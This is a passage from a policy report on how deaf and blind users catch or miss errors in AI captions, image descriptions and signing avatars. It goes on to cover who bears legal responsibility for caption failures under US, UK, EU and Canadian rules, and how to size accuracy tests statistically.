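*Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues, 2025) found more support for marking uncertain words. The researchers worked with pupils at a school for the deaf who read captions in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, through augmented-reality glasses. During the design stage, one pupil said that knowing which words were wrong would make it possible to lip-read those words instead. The researchers then had 24 pupils aged 13 to 19 read captions from five lessons, with uncertain words either unmarked or marked with italics, bold, an emoticon or a red squiggly underline.

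The pupils preferred the red squiggly line, which they knew from word processors, and rated its clarity 4.2 out of 5. They gave the unmarked captions 1.2, but they were rating the clarity of the visual cue, and those captions had none. The unmarked captions were significantly less distracting than any of the marked ones.

The two studies may disagree because the pupils helped to design the markings, or because a lesson leaves more time to look at them than a business meeting does. Both studies relied on what participants said about the markings and did not test whether the markings stopped anyone from believing a wrong caption. For a patient, that matters more than her preferred style.

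According to the review of earlier research in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), highlighting doubtful words for people correcting transcripts slightly improved their accuracy at best and didn't make them faster. It could also draw their attention away from errors the software hadn't highlighted. Other researchers highlighted the words the software was confident about. Some found that this improved comprehension, while others found no significant benefit.

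Anyone who uses confidence scores has to choose a threshold below which a word counts as doubtful. Suppose the captions of a medical appointment contain 1,000 words, 20 of them wrong. With a high threshold, the software might mark 100 words, including 15 of the wrong ones, and the patient would have to question 85 correct words. With a lower threshold, it might mark only 20 words, including eight of the wrong ones. The 12 unmarked errors would then look more trustworthy than if the software had marked nothing.

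A missing "not" is even harder to flag than a wrong word, because there is no word on the screen to underline. Software could mark a possible gap, but only if it detected that it might have missed something.

The speaker is often better placed to catch the mistake than the person relying on the captions, because the speaker knows what was said. Berke and Huenerfauth proposed giving speakers feedback during one-on-one meetings so that they could change how they spoke. A doctor who saw "Take it with ibuprofen" on her own screen could correct it at once, but she would have the extra task of reading the captions while she talked.

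### How blind users came to believe wrong descriptions

Blind people have the same problem with AI descriptions of images, which they usually hear through a screen reader, software that reads the contents of a screen aloud. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues studied this problem with an early generation of the technology in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017). They asked six blind or nearly blind Twitter users to go through 14 tweets with automatic descriptions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some descriptions would be wrong, and the descriptions included phrases such as "I am not really confident".

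Participants mostly believed the wrong descriptions. When a description didn't fit the tweet, they made up an explanation that connected the two. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote about proving wrong the people who say "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the software described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman decided the man must be older, which would explain the text.

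The same woman had said she only half trusted the descriptions and normally checked a picture with her daughter before sharing it. She then said she would probably have shared the Clinton tweet, thinking it was about a skateboarder. People's accounts of how carefully they check may therefore be unreliable, and most of the newer evidence about blind users' checking habits comes from such accounts.

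MacLeod and colleagues also tested the wording of warnings in an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some participants heard how likely the description was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), while others heard how likely it was to be wrong. When the description didn't fit the tweet, the second group trusted it less, averaging 1.8 on a three-point scale compared with 2.0 for the first group. The wording made no difference to trust in descriptions that fitted. A good warning should lower trust only in descriptions that don't fit, as this wording did, but the effect was small.

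The warnings also relied on the software's own estimate of its accuracy. The software identified a picture of an alligator on a golf course as a horse, with 98% confidence. One version of the warning read, "There's no way I'm wrong about this," and a warning like that makes the error more dangerous.

### How well blind users catch errors today

Current AI models can write several paragraphs about a photograph and answer questions about it. A description that is otherwise correct can still get a small detail wrong, such as "6mg" for "8mg" on a medicine label. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) measured how well 15 blind people, some with light perception, could find unreliable claims in such descriptions.

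Each participant considered nine images, including a map, a medicine bottle and a chart. For three images, they got one description. For another three, they got a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the last three, they got a combined version of the nine descriptions, with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that were false, speculative or matters of opinion.

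| What participants read | Claims flagged per image | Factual errors caught, in total | False alarms, in total | Reliability rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 7 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 42 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 63 | 13 | 3.93 |

Given a single description, participants caught only seven factual errors in 45 readings, even though they were looking for mistakes. They judged the text mainly by its style. Missing details accounted for more than half of the claims they flagged as unreliable, and tentative wording accounted for others. One participant thought a chart description was very reliable because it "sounded more factual", although it was among those with the most factual errors. A more fluent model could therefore be harder to check even if it makes fewer mistakes.

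Comparing descriptions clearly helped participants find errors, but the table overstates how much, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. The counts don't show what share of the errors participants caught. Chen and colleagues also chose difficult images, so their results don't show how often everyday descriptions are wrong. The models they tested are out of date, but blind users of newer models still can't check a description by looking at the picture.

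Comparison fails when every model makes the same mistake. If all three read a smudged "8mg" as "6mg", the summary lists "6mg" as a point of agreement, and the user trusts it more. One participant felt "pretty secure" about claims on which the models agreed. Participants also made the opposite mistake, as when one flagged a correct detail about Romania because only some models had mentioned it.

A similar comparison might work for captions. If one speech recogniser wrote "take it" and another wrote "don't take it", software could mark a disagreement that a confidence score might miss. But most participants found the list of nine descriptions too much to process, and a deaf patient in conversation doesn't have four minutes to consider each sentence. She would need a very short signal, and even that might distract her as much as the underlining.

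### Which tasks blind users won't leave to AI

Blind people already make such comparisons by running a photo through several apps, retaking it from another angle or asking the same question again. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) generally trusted AI less to locate objects than to do other tasks. One trusted descriptions of a whole scene, while another asked about colours several times to see whether the answer stayed the same. For medication labels and medical reports, participants wanted confirmation from a sighted person or from several AI tools. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) also said they would double-check anything about medicine.

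Users can sometimes detect errors through touch or prior knowledge. *SceneScout* (2025) tested AI descriptions of streets, which could help blind people plan a walk. One participant said, "I don't trust nothing until I touch that pedestrian signal." In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a participant who already knew the subject caught a wrong measurement without any warning from the software. Neither method helps someone check an AI's reading of the dose printed on an unfamiliar bottle.

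Users may also blame themselves for the software's mistakes. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* found that people often couldn't tell a bad photo from a bad prediction. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one participant said. Someone who assumes her photo was blurred will take another and is unlikely to report a fault to the company.

Tools that explain AI decisions often don't help blind people, because their makers designed them for sighted people. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) gives the example of heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes ImageExplorer, a more accessible approach that lets blind people explore an image by touch, in layers. Participants who used it became more sceptical of AI errors. The paper argues that undetected errors result from how designers build the systems rather than from poor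 judgement by users.

### Errors in computer-generated signing

Signers who find English captions hard to read may prefer a signing avatar, an animated figure that translates text or speech into sign language. Its errors can be as hard to notice as caption errors. *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability* (2025) reports a test with nine signers in Berlin, one of them a hearing interpreter. Signers often mouth words as they sign, but the avatar didn't, and without mouthing, the sign for the city of Hannover is identical to the sign for "blue".

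If the avatar's sign for "Hannover" could be mistaken for "blue", a viewer could work out the meaning in a sentence about where a train was going, but she would have more trouble with a list of names. Participants understood the avatar slightly less well on average when they could adjust it than when it was fixed. The study measured comprehension, which makes it more useful than a survey of preferences, but it was small and didn't test whether viewers noticed when they had misunderstood the avatar.

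### Why people use these tools despite the errors

Many blind people would rather have a description that may be wrong than wait for a perfect one. One participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study, a software developer, still preferred more information after learning how bad some of the descriptions were, saying, "I can make that decision whether I want to trust it or not." Another participant preferred to get less information if she could rely on it.

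The developer's argument is partly about independence. The woman who checked pictures with her daughter described the daughter's exasperation at being asked again. An AI tool is available at any hour, and users can ask it as many questions as they like. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues wanted to use such a tool to choose clothes, help a child with a workbook and pick photos to post. In a 2025 diary study, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, participants rated their satisfaction with an AI description app at 4.15 out of 5 and their trust in it at 3.75, so people can find a tool useful without fully trusting it.

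Privacy is another reason. A blind man may not want his neighbour to read his test results, and an AI tool can spare him that, although the company that runs it may receive the photo. But medical reports are among the things that users most want a sighted person to confirm, so the tool gives him little independence with documents he would especially like to keep private.

These are good reasons to let people use imperfect tools, but weaker reasons for a clinic to rely on one. The developer chose to take the risk with a tweet, while a patient whose clinic offers only automatic captions didn't choose the risk. He also assumes he can decide when to trust a description, and the experiments suggest that people often can't.

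### What would show that warnings are enough

Warnings would be an adequate remedy if the people who got them made about as few harmful mistakes as people who could hear the speech or see the image. Researchers could test this by adding warnings to the kind of comprehension test that would help them choose between caption scores. They would randomly assign deaf participants to get captions with or without warnings, and wouldn't tell them beforehand that the test was about errors. They could run the same test with blind participants, using descriptions of medicine labels.

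The researchers would also have to check that participants still acted on correct information, because a warning on every caption might prevent mistakes by making people ignore the captions. Participants would also need a realistic way to resolve their doubts. A patient can ask her doctor to repeat a sentence, but a blind man alone with a bottle of tablets may have nobody to ask.

Suppose 5 in 100 hearing patients misunderstand an instruction in a way that could hurt them, compared with 20 in 100 deaf patients who read captions without warnings. If adding warnings reduced the number of deaf patients who misunderstand to about 5 in 100, without making patients disregard correct advice, a clinic could reasonably rely on the warnings. If the number fell only to 15, the warnings would still be worth having, but the clinic would also need to improve the captions or provide a human captioner.

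## Who bears the cost of failure and who should carry the duty

A clinic that needs better captions usually can't fix the software. It gets the captions as part of a video-call product, and the maker of that product may get them from another company. Several organisations can therefore contribute to one wrong caption, while the person who acts on it often suffers most of the harm.

### One wrong word, from developer to reader

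Suppose a county health department hires a production company to make a video about storing insulin. The presenter says, "You shouldn't freeze insulin." The county posts the video on a hosting platform, which adds automatic captions from a vendor. The vendor uses another company's speech recognition model. The caption reads, "You should freeze insulin." A deaf resident with diabetes follows this advice and ruins a month's supply.

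| Who | What they could have done | Would they notice the error? | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model on words like "shouldn't" | Only if a customer reports it | Almost nothing |
| Caption vendor | Flag doubtful words or offer human review | Probably not, since nobody there watches the video | Little, unless its contract includes a penalty |
| Platform | Ask the uploader to review captions before they appear | Only if a user reports it | Little |
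| Production company | Compare the captions with its script | Yes, if someone reads them | Perhaps a request for a correction |
| County | Pay for checked captions and review them before posting | Yes, if staff check | Staff time, and possibly a legal complaint |
| Deaf resident | Ask someone else to confirm the advice | Perhaps only after using the insulin | Her insulin, her time and possibly her health |

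The production company could have prevented the mistake most easily, because it had the script. At the rate Mishra and colleagues measured for television, correcting captions for a five-minute video takes about 19 minutes. If nobody corrects them and 40 deaf residents each spend half an hour confirming the advice with a pharmacist, that adds up to 20 hours. Those hours don't appear in anyone's budget, so skipping the check appears to save money.

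Customers can't be relied on to punish companies for bad captions by going elsewhere. Viewers have to notice an error before they can object to it, and there are too few dependent users for most companies to miss their money. When the FCC first regulated television captions in 1997, it thought viewers could respond to bad captions by cancelling subscriptions or not buying advertised products, according to a talk by an FCC official in 3Play Media's *FCC Explains 2016 Order on Captioning Responsibility*. The resident in the example has even less influence than those viewers, because she is not the platform's customer and can't easily move to another county.

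### When a public body buys its captions

Under the Justice Department's web rule, the county is still responsible even if it hires a contractor. The rule covers content that a government provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", as the department noted in the Federal Register (2026) when it postponed the deadlines. The health department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) uses the same wording for hospitals and clinics that receive federal funding.

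The web rule exempts content that other people post without any such arrangement, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*. If a resident uploads her own video to the county's page, the rule doesn't require the county to caption it, but it does require captions on the insulin video because the county paid for it.

The web rule applies to the county, so the county has to use its contracts to pass any duty on to the production company, the platform or the vendor. A contract might require the contractor to provide checked captions, or only to cover the county's legal costs. Covering those costs protects the county's budget, but it doesn't correct the caption or replace the resident's insulin.

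### How the FCC divides responsibility for television

The FCC ran into the same problem with television contracts. From 1997 it held only distributors responsible for captions, meaning the stations and the cable and satellite companies that deliver programmes to people's homes. But the networks and programme owners, which the FCC calls programmers, usually hire the captioning companies. A cable company could therefore be held responsible for caption errors it had no part in making.

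In a 2016 order, summarised in the Federal Register (2016), the FCC explained why contracts between distributors and programmers might not be enough. Some distributors lacked the money or influence to enforce them. Even when a distributor could enforce its contract, the programmer might cover the distributor's losses instead of fixing the captions. Distributors could also rely on a programmer's certificate that it had met the captioning requirements, provided they didn't know it was false. Because programmers had no direct duty under the rules, the FCC might then have nobody to penalise.

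The order made each company responsible for the quality problems "primarily within its control". Programmers are responsible for errors in making captions and sending them to the distributor, while distributors are responsible for faulty equipment and for failing to pass captions on intact. If a programme has no captions, the distributor remains primarily responsible, but the FCC can also act against the programmer. The FCC had already divided duties similarly for television programmes shown online. The Federal Register's *Closed Captioning of Internet Protocol-Delivered Video Programming* (2012) describes rules that require programme owners to supply caption files and distributors to display them or pass them on.

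A television viewer doesn't have to work out which company caused the problem. She can complain to her distributor or to the FCC. If she goes to the FCC, the complaint can pass through three stages:

1. The distributor has 30 days to check its signal, its equipment and, if necessary, the viewer's set-top box. It must fix the problem or certify that the cause lies elsewhere.
2. If the problem was already in the signal the distributor received, the programmer has 30 days to fix it or certify that it was outside the programmer's control.
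3. If neither company accepts responsibility and they haven't traced the fault to someone else's device, they must investigate together. The distributor has another 30 days to report what they did.

The viewer could wait about 90 days for an answer about a programme she watched once. The checks are also better at finding technical faults than wrong words. A distributor that records its signal after a complaint can find equipment that is still garbling captions, but the recording may not include the programme in which "shouldn't" became "should".

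The order places no direct duty on captioning companies or on the developers of their software. If a network's speech recognition software reverses the meaning of an instruction, the network is responsible. But the FCC lists changing captioning vendors among the steps a company might take after repeated failures, so vendors could lose business over bad captions.

### What the FCC changed in 2026

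The 2016 order also required programmers to register with the FCC and certify every year that their captions complied. A false certificate would itself be a violation, which would help give the FCC someone to penalise. Programmers still haven't had to file anything, because the FCC's website isn't finished.

The FCC's August 2026 order lets community channels and cable networks file on behalf of their programmers. Once the amended rules take effect, distributors will also no longer have to use their "best efforts" to collect caption quality certificates from programmers.

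The FCC reasoned that a second certificate for the same programme would add work without making anyone more accountable. It estimated that, once filing begins, about 290,000 programmers would each save half an hour a year, worth $2.41 million in total after subtracting the cost of extra work for community channels.

Accessibility groups raised little opposition. In 2017 they supported a request to excuse community programme-makers from filing, but warned that it "could risk unintended consequences for caption quality". They asked the FCC to consider this risk in its educational work. They didn't comment on the 2024 proposal that led to the new order. In 2025 several groups, including TDI and the Hearing Loss Association of America, said they didn't object to requiring programmers to register and certify.

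The groups' caution was reasonable, but the change probably does little harm. A network can sign a certificate without reading any of its captions, so the certificate is useful mainly because it gives the FCC a named company to hold responsible for what it certified. A certificate from the network still does that. Under the existing rule, distributors must keep trying to collect certificates until programmers start filing their own, which should prevent a gap if the FCC keeps to that sequence.

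The FCC's order leaves captioning duties in place, despite the headline of Keys (2026), *FCC ends enforcement of closed captions on public access TV*. Most community channels were already exempt, usually because they bring in less than $3 million a year. Keys reported that the changes would take effect at the end of September, but the order applies a similar timetable only to a new definition. The filing changes must wait for a review by the White House budget office.

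### Videos outside the captioning rules

The US captioning statute also excludes "consumer-generated media". If a nurse posts her own video about insulin on a social media site, the FCC's television caption rules don't apply, even if her video has more viewers than the county's. Canada has a similar gap. The CRTC said leaving social media creators out of its streaming policy was consistent with the country's broadcasting law and the government's policy direction.

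If everyone who uploads a video had professional captioning duties, regulators couldn't realistically check them all, and some volunteers would stop posting. These objections are weaker for a large platform that generates the captions itself. It can afford to test its software, and a single fault may affect millions of videos. A law could exempt the nurse and still require the platform to investigate when its captions repeatedly reverse medical instructions.

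The *Communications, Video, and Technology Accessibility Act*, a US Senate discussion draft from Senator Markey's office, would add consumer-generated media to the part of the statute that covers captions and audio description. The gap has been even wider in Britain, where streaming services have so far had no statutory duty to provide subtitles, although television channels do, according to Ofcom's *Television and on-demand programme services* (2026).

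### Channel 4's missing subtitles

Access features can also disappear, as they did on Channel 4, a British public service broadcaster. On 25 September 2021, a fire-suppression system released gas in a London building used by Red Bee Media, the contractor that prepared Channel 4's programmes and subtitles for transmission. The shock wave destroyed many of the servers. Channel 4's picture and sound returned that evening, but its subtitles were missing for about four weeks on most platforms and about eight weeks on Freesat, a satellite service.

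Ofcom's *Broadcast Centre Incident Review* (2022) reports that Channel 4 designed its backup site in 2013 without audio description or signing because it expected to use the site only for short periods. The site was supposed to carry subtitles, but Channel 4's rehearsals never sent the site's output through the distribution network, so they missed the fault that stopped the subtitles from working.

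Channel 5 used the same contractor, Red Bee, but tested its backup live on air every three months. Its pre-recorded subtitles worked as soon as it switched to the backup. It still lost some subtitles a few days later, when it ran out of programmes that Red Bee had prepared before the accident.

Deaf viewers also lost time because of poor information. Programme guides kept listing Channel 4's shows as subtitled until 14 October, so people sat down to watch and found they couldn't follow them. Channel 4 took 12 days to publish a detailed statement and made no announcement on its own channels for almost three weeks.

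Ofcom's *Provision of subtitling* (2022) found that Channel 4 had broken its licence, which required subtitles on at least 90% of its programmes over the year, because only 85.41% had them on Freesat. Channel 4 argued that Ofcom should average the figures for six platforms, which gave 90.32%. Ofcom refused because extra subtitles on cable don't help someone who only has Freesat. It accepted that the accident that caused the shortfall was outside Channel 4's direct control, but held the broadcaster "ultimately responsible" for its backup systems and for meeting its subtitling duties. Ofcom also found that Channel 4 had failed to keep viewers properly informed.

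Ofcom imposed no penalty, citing Channel 4's strong record and its promises to improve. On the other platforms, the channel met its quota with 91.3%, despite going almost a month without subtitles. A channel that normally subtitles everything could lose its subtitles for 36 days in a row and still reach 90% for the year. Ofcom recognised this weakness and said it would consider treating subtitles as an essential part of a broadcast, like picture and sound. It later proposed no longer counting poor-quality subtitles towards the quota, according to RXTV info.

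### What complaints can and can't show

Complaints gave a clear sign that something had gone wrong at Channel 4. The broadcaster received 2,807 messages and calls from viewers in the first five days, 2,779 of them about subtitles. But Ofcom gives a total of just under 3,000 from 26 September to 31 October. If the two counts cover the same kinds of contact, Channel 4 received fewer than 200 more in the following month, although subtitles were still missing for most of that month. Anyone who looked only at the October figures might have thought Channel 4 had nearly solved the problem.

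Only 28 of the early contacts were about audio description, which had also disappeared completely. Fewer people use audio description, and Channel 4 offered it on fewer programmes, so the low count isn't a measure of how much the loss mattered to those who used it. Ofcom received about 500 complaints, roughly one for every six contacts with Channel 4, so a regulator that counts only its own complaints will underestimate how many people a failure affects.

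These complaints were about missing subtitles, which viewers are much more likely to report than believable wrong words.

The FCC's system can also miss serious one-off errors. The FCC acts against poor caption quality mainly when complaints show a pattern, and under the 2016 order, several complaints about a single incident don't count as a pattern. If 500 people complained about one reversed instruction in a health programme, those complaints alone wouldn't trigger the usual process.

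The FCC also doesn't ask viewers to name the captioning software, which they would rarely know. If 50 stations use the same faulty software and each gets two complaints, the software has caused 100 complaints, but no single station has many. The FCC could spot this only by asking the stations which software they used and comparing their answers.

### Three places to put the duty

The main duty could fall on the body that serves the public, such as the county or Channel 4. The reader already deals with this body, and it knows what depends on the information. The county, for example, can decide that a video about insulin needs a human check while one about a village fair doesn't. If it could escape responsibility by hiring a contractor, it would have an incentive to choose the cheapest one.

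However, many public bodies have little influence over the companies that supply their captions. The US has about 90,000 local governments, and more than half serve fewer than 50,000 people, according to census figures cited by the FCC. A small town can't make a large platform change its software, and thousands of towns would waste effort by testing the same product separately. They could share test results or buy captioning together, but they would still need the platform to cooperate in fixing faults in its software.

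Placing the duty on the platform would address that problem. The platform chooses the caption software and decides whether to show captions before anyone has reviewed them. It can also see error reports from all its customers, and one repair can help them all. The FCC's rules for video calls already require the service itself to provide accurate captions.

A platform doesn't know which of its millions of videos contain medical instructions, and it can't control a customer's bad microphone. If it had to pay for every error, it might switch off automatic captions for videos that nobody had checked. A duty to test its captions, offer an easy way to correct them and fix recurring faults would give it less reason to switch captions off.

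A company also partly chooses how much control it has. Streaming services told the CRTC that they couldn't guarantee captions on many advertisements because other companies selected the ads. The CRTC accepted this and required captions only on promotional material that the services make themselves. It expected them to pass on any captions that came with other companies' ads. If a company is excused because it lacks control, it has less reason to negotiate for more. Ofcom avoided this problem by holding Channel 4 responsible for a service the broadcaster had outsourced.

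The third candidate is the model developer. Caption vendors can add checks, but the developer may be the only company able to correct an error in the model itself. If a model often leaves out words like "not", retraining it could improve every product that uses it.

Making developers responsible for individual captions is a problem because other companies' choices affect the result. A model that does well on recordings can do badly on live speech that arrives in tiny pieces. Anyone can download and modify some models, including Whisper, for free, so the developer may never know that a county is using one to caption health advice. It would be fairer to require developers to publish what they know about their models' errors and to correct serious faults that customers report.

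The law can combine these duties. The deaf resident should be able to complain to the county without first finding out who made the speech model, much as a television viewer can complain to her distributor. The platform needs its own duty, enforceable by a regulator, because a small county can't rely on its contract any more than a small cable company could. These duties wouldn't replace the resident's insulin unless someone also had to compensate her. If the county had to pay for it, it would probably find 19 minutes of checking worthwhile.

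## How accessibility duties could shape testing and monitoring of auxiliary AI outputs

A platform with a duty to provide accurate captions has to measure how often they are wrong, and regulators and customers need evidence that its figures are right. The tests, monitoring and records that provide this evidence are called assurance. AI laws already require makers of risky systems to test them, but they usually judge risk by what the maker intends a system to do. Caption companies intend only to show speech as text, so their systems may not count as risky.

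### Why the EU AI Act misses most captions

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery, or if its use appears on a list that includes hiring, education and the courts. Both tests depend heavily on the system's "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

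In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for "user assistance" or "convenience" don't count. This would exclude captions intended only to assist users, even though a caption that drops the "not" from a doctor's warning could put a patient in hospital.

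In its draft guidance, the European Commission says that software for transcribing court hearings isn't high-risk merely because its transcripts may become evidence and "inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights". The software only records what people said and doesn't help the judge interpret the facts or the law. By this reasoning, its classification doesn't change even if a deaf defendant depends on its captions to follow her own trial.

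A good reason to classify systems by purpose is that companies can work out in advance which rules apply to them. If a single dependent user made a system high-risk, every captioning tool, even one used mostly for cooking videos, would need the full set of documents and assessments.

The AI Act's accessibility duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Under Article 16(l), their providers must meet the requirements of two EU accessibility directives, one for public bodies' websites and apps and one for consumer products and services. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 16* gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The July amendments postponed both dates.

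Software that scores job interviews is high-risk, so its provider will have to make it accessible, which could include captioning the questions. The same captions on a call with a doctor would normally fall outside Article 16.

The European Disability Forum (2022) complained that the original AI Act proposal had no mandatory accessibility requirements and left accessibility to voluntary codes for systems that weren't high-risk. The final law added Article 16(l), which makes accessibility mandatory for high-risk systems, but kept voluntary codes for everything else. In *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems*, the forum argued for accessibility duties at every level of risk, because a smart-home control that is harmless to most people can endanger someone who can't operate it. This argument applies at least as well to captions.

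### What the European Accessibility Act covers

The European Accessibility Act (*Directive (EU) 2019/882*, 2019), the second of the directives in Article 16(l), bases its criteria on what a disabled person can do with a product, including "usage without hearing" and "usage with limited hearing". A product that relies on sound must offer at least one way to use it without hearing, even if the company calls its captions a minor extra.

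The act has applied through national laws since 28 June 2025 to a fixed list of consumer products and services, including computers, smartphones, ticket machines, e-readers, telephone and messaging services, banking, online shopping, e-books, parts of passenger transport, and services that give access to television and streaming. The act exempts service companies with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million. Larger companies can claim that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden.

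Healthcare and employment aren't on the list. The act probably covers a video-call service that people use at home, but it doesn't cover the clinic that chooses that service for appointments. It also sets no limit on caption errors. Services that give access to television must deliver subtitles in full and in time with the sound, but this duty doesn't cover whether the words are right.

### Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI

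In December 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada, the federal standards body, published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2) as the country's first national standard on accessible AI. It covers AI systems that make decisions about disabled people "or otherwise impact" them. That wording is broad enough to include captions, whatever their maker intended.

An organisation that follows the standard must check that its systems work about as well for disabled people as for others, and report disabled people's results separately. It must pay disabled people or their organisations to test a system before using it, and have neutral experts check a system's accessibility before buying it. It must also keep a public registry of harms.

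The standard is voluntary, although it uses "shall" throughout. Accessibility Standards Canada can't enforce it, but can recommend it to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act. The standard doesn't appear to have become mandatory by early December 2026. A government department or a bank could still bind a supplier to it by contract.

The standard contains no accuracy figures because its drafters thought that precise specifications would not suit disabled people's varied needs or keep up with changes in AI. They also wrote much of it with automated decisions in mind, such as who gets a loan, so it fits captions less well. Deaf and hearing people on the same call see the same captions, so the word error rate is identical for both groups. A company could therefore truthfully report equal accuracy even if only deaf users were missing what a doctor said on a call. Separate results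 for different groups are useful for captions only if they measure what each group understood or how well the software recognises speakers with different voices.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Limit on caption errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 16(l) | Law, but not yet applicable | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None of its own |
| European Accessibility Act | Law, applicable since June 2025 | Businesses that supply listed consumer products and services | None |
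| CAN-ASC-6.2 | Voluntary standard | Organisations that adopt it | None, but requires comparable accuracy |
| European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI | Draft from May 2026, and not binding even when final | Providers and users of AI systems, and regulators | None |
| MITRE working group's test method | Recommendation to the FCC | Captioned telephone companies | None, but measures errors and delay |

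### A testing scheme for captions

These documents and the existing caption rules contain most of what a workable assurance scheme needs. The table sets out seven steps for a company that provides captioned video calls to clinics. The last column lists proposals that go beyond these precedents.

| Step | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Identify dependent users and critical settings | CAN-ASC-6.2 gives priority to risks for disabled people | Asking callers whether they depend on captions |
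| Limit serious errors | Canada requires a score of 98 for live English television | Separate limits for each group and setting |
| Test with disabled people | CAN-ASC-6.2 requires paid testing before use | Testing whether readers understood the call |
| Retest after model updates | CAN-ASC-6.2 requires contracts that a buyer can end if performance drops | A test before every update |
| Monitor live use | Canadian broadcasters score live English captions monthly | Regular checks of private video calls |
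| Offer error reports and human fallback | The CRTC encourages an error button, and CAN-ASC-6.2 requires a human alternative | A button for everyone on the call |
| Publish results | The CRTC plans to publish complaint numbers | Publishing serious errors by group and setting |

Of these precedents, only the Canadian television rules were clearly binding by early December 2026. The CRTC's orders for streaming services were still proposals in May.

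Most people who turn on captions can hear, so the company can't identify who depends on captions by counting who uses them. It could ask callers on each call whether they can follow it without captions, since dependence changes with the situation, as it did for the lip-readers whose doctors wore masks. The answer reveals something about a person's health, so callers should be free to decline, and the company should use it only to set up the call and count dependent users. The clinic knows what each appointment is about, so it could mark the critical ones.

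The limit for serious errors needs to be set carefully, because one in 10,000 words is looser than it sounds. If a doctor speaks 1,500 words in an appointment, that limit allows a serious error in about one appointment in seven. A limit of one in 100,000 words would allow one in about one appointment in 67. The looser limit might be enough for a chat between colleagues.

CAN-ASC-6.2 requires organisations to work with national disability organisations to set thresholds for unacceptable harm, which would keep a company from setting the threshold at whatever its software already achieves. For medical captions, they could start from how often patients who can hear misunderstand their doctors.

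### Designing the test

A working group convened by MITRE designed a test for captioned telephones that would need few changes for video calls. The group recommended unscripted conversations on topics people discuss in real calls, with background noise and bad connections. It said the speakers should include elderly people, children under eight and people with deaf accents. It also recommended that test calls mostly match the mix of real calls, but include a higher share of emergency calls because so much depends on them.

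Adding extra emergency calls to a test changes the average result, so the company should report results for those calls separately. Otherwise, good results on birthday calls could offset poor results on emergency calls.

The working group also wanted an independent organisation to run the tests and keep the recordings secret while they were in use. If companies could train their software on the test recordings, their scores would improve without any benefit to callers. Companies could challenge their results before a separate body, and the tester would publish recordings once it stopped using them.

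The company can use recordings to measure the software's errors, but not how much a deaf person understood. To measure understanding, it would pay deaf and hard-of-hearing people to take a comprehension test, like the one that could decide which caption score to use. It could run this slower test once a year and use the recordings more often.

### How many words to check

A tester who checks only a few minutes of speech can get a flattering or unfair result by chance. If errors occur independently of each other, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

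Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the error rate and n the number of words checked. For software that is 99% accurate, p is 0.01.

| Words checked | Expected errors | Margin | Range around 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7 | 0.74 points | 98.3% to 99.7% |
| 7,000 | 70 | 0.23 points | 98.8% to 99.2% |

A tester who checks 700 words can't reliably tell software that is 98.5% accurate from software that is 99.5% accurate. Checking ten times as many words only cuts the margin of error to about a third, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

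Comparing accuracy between groups of speakers requires an even larger sample of words. Suppose captions are 99% accurate for one group and 98% for another. With 700 words from each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 7,000 words from each, the margin falls to about 0.4 points, and the gap is clear. The working group advised against basing policy on differences that fall within the margin of error.

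Caption errors cluster in particular calls, so 700 words from one call give a less precise estimate of the error rate than 700 words from many calls. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of words from each call and r is how strongly errors within a call are correlated (0 if they are independent).

It is better to spread the sampled words over many calls than to take them all from a few. Suppose r is only 0.01. If the tester takes 700 words from each of ten calls, the margin for the 7,000 words rises from 0.23 to about 0.66 points, which is hardly better than 700 independent words would give. With 70 words from each of 100 calls, the margin is about 0.30 points.

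Testing for serious errors requires much larger samples because they are rare. If software makes one serious error in 10,000 words, a tester who checks 7,000 words has about a 50% chance of finding none. A tester who finds no serious errors in n words can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, again assuming independence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would have to check 30,000 words and find no serious errors, which is more than three hours of speech at 150 words a minute. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 33 hours of speech with no serious errors.

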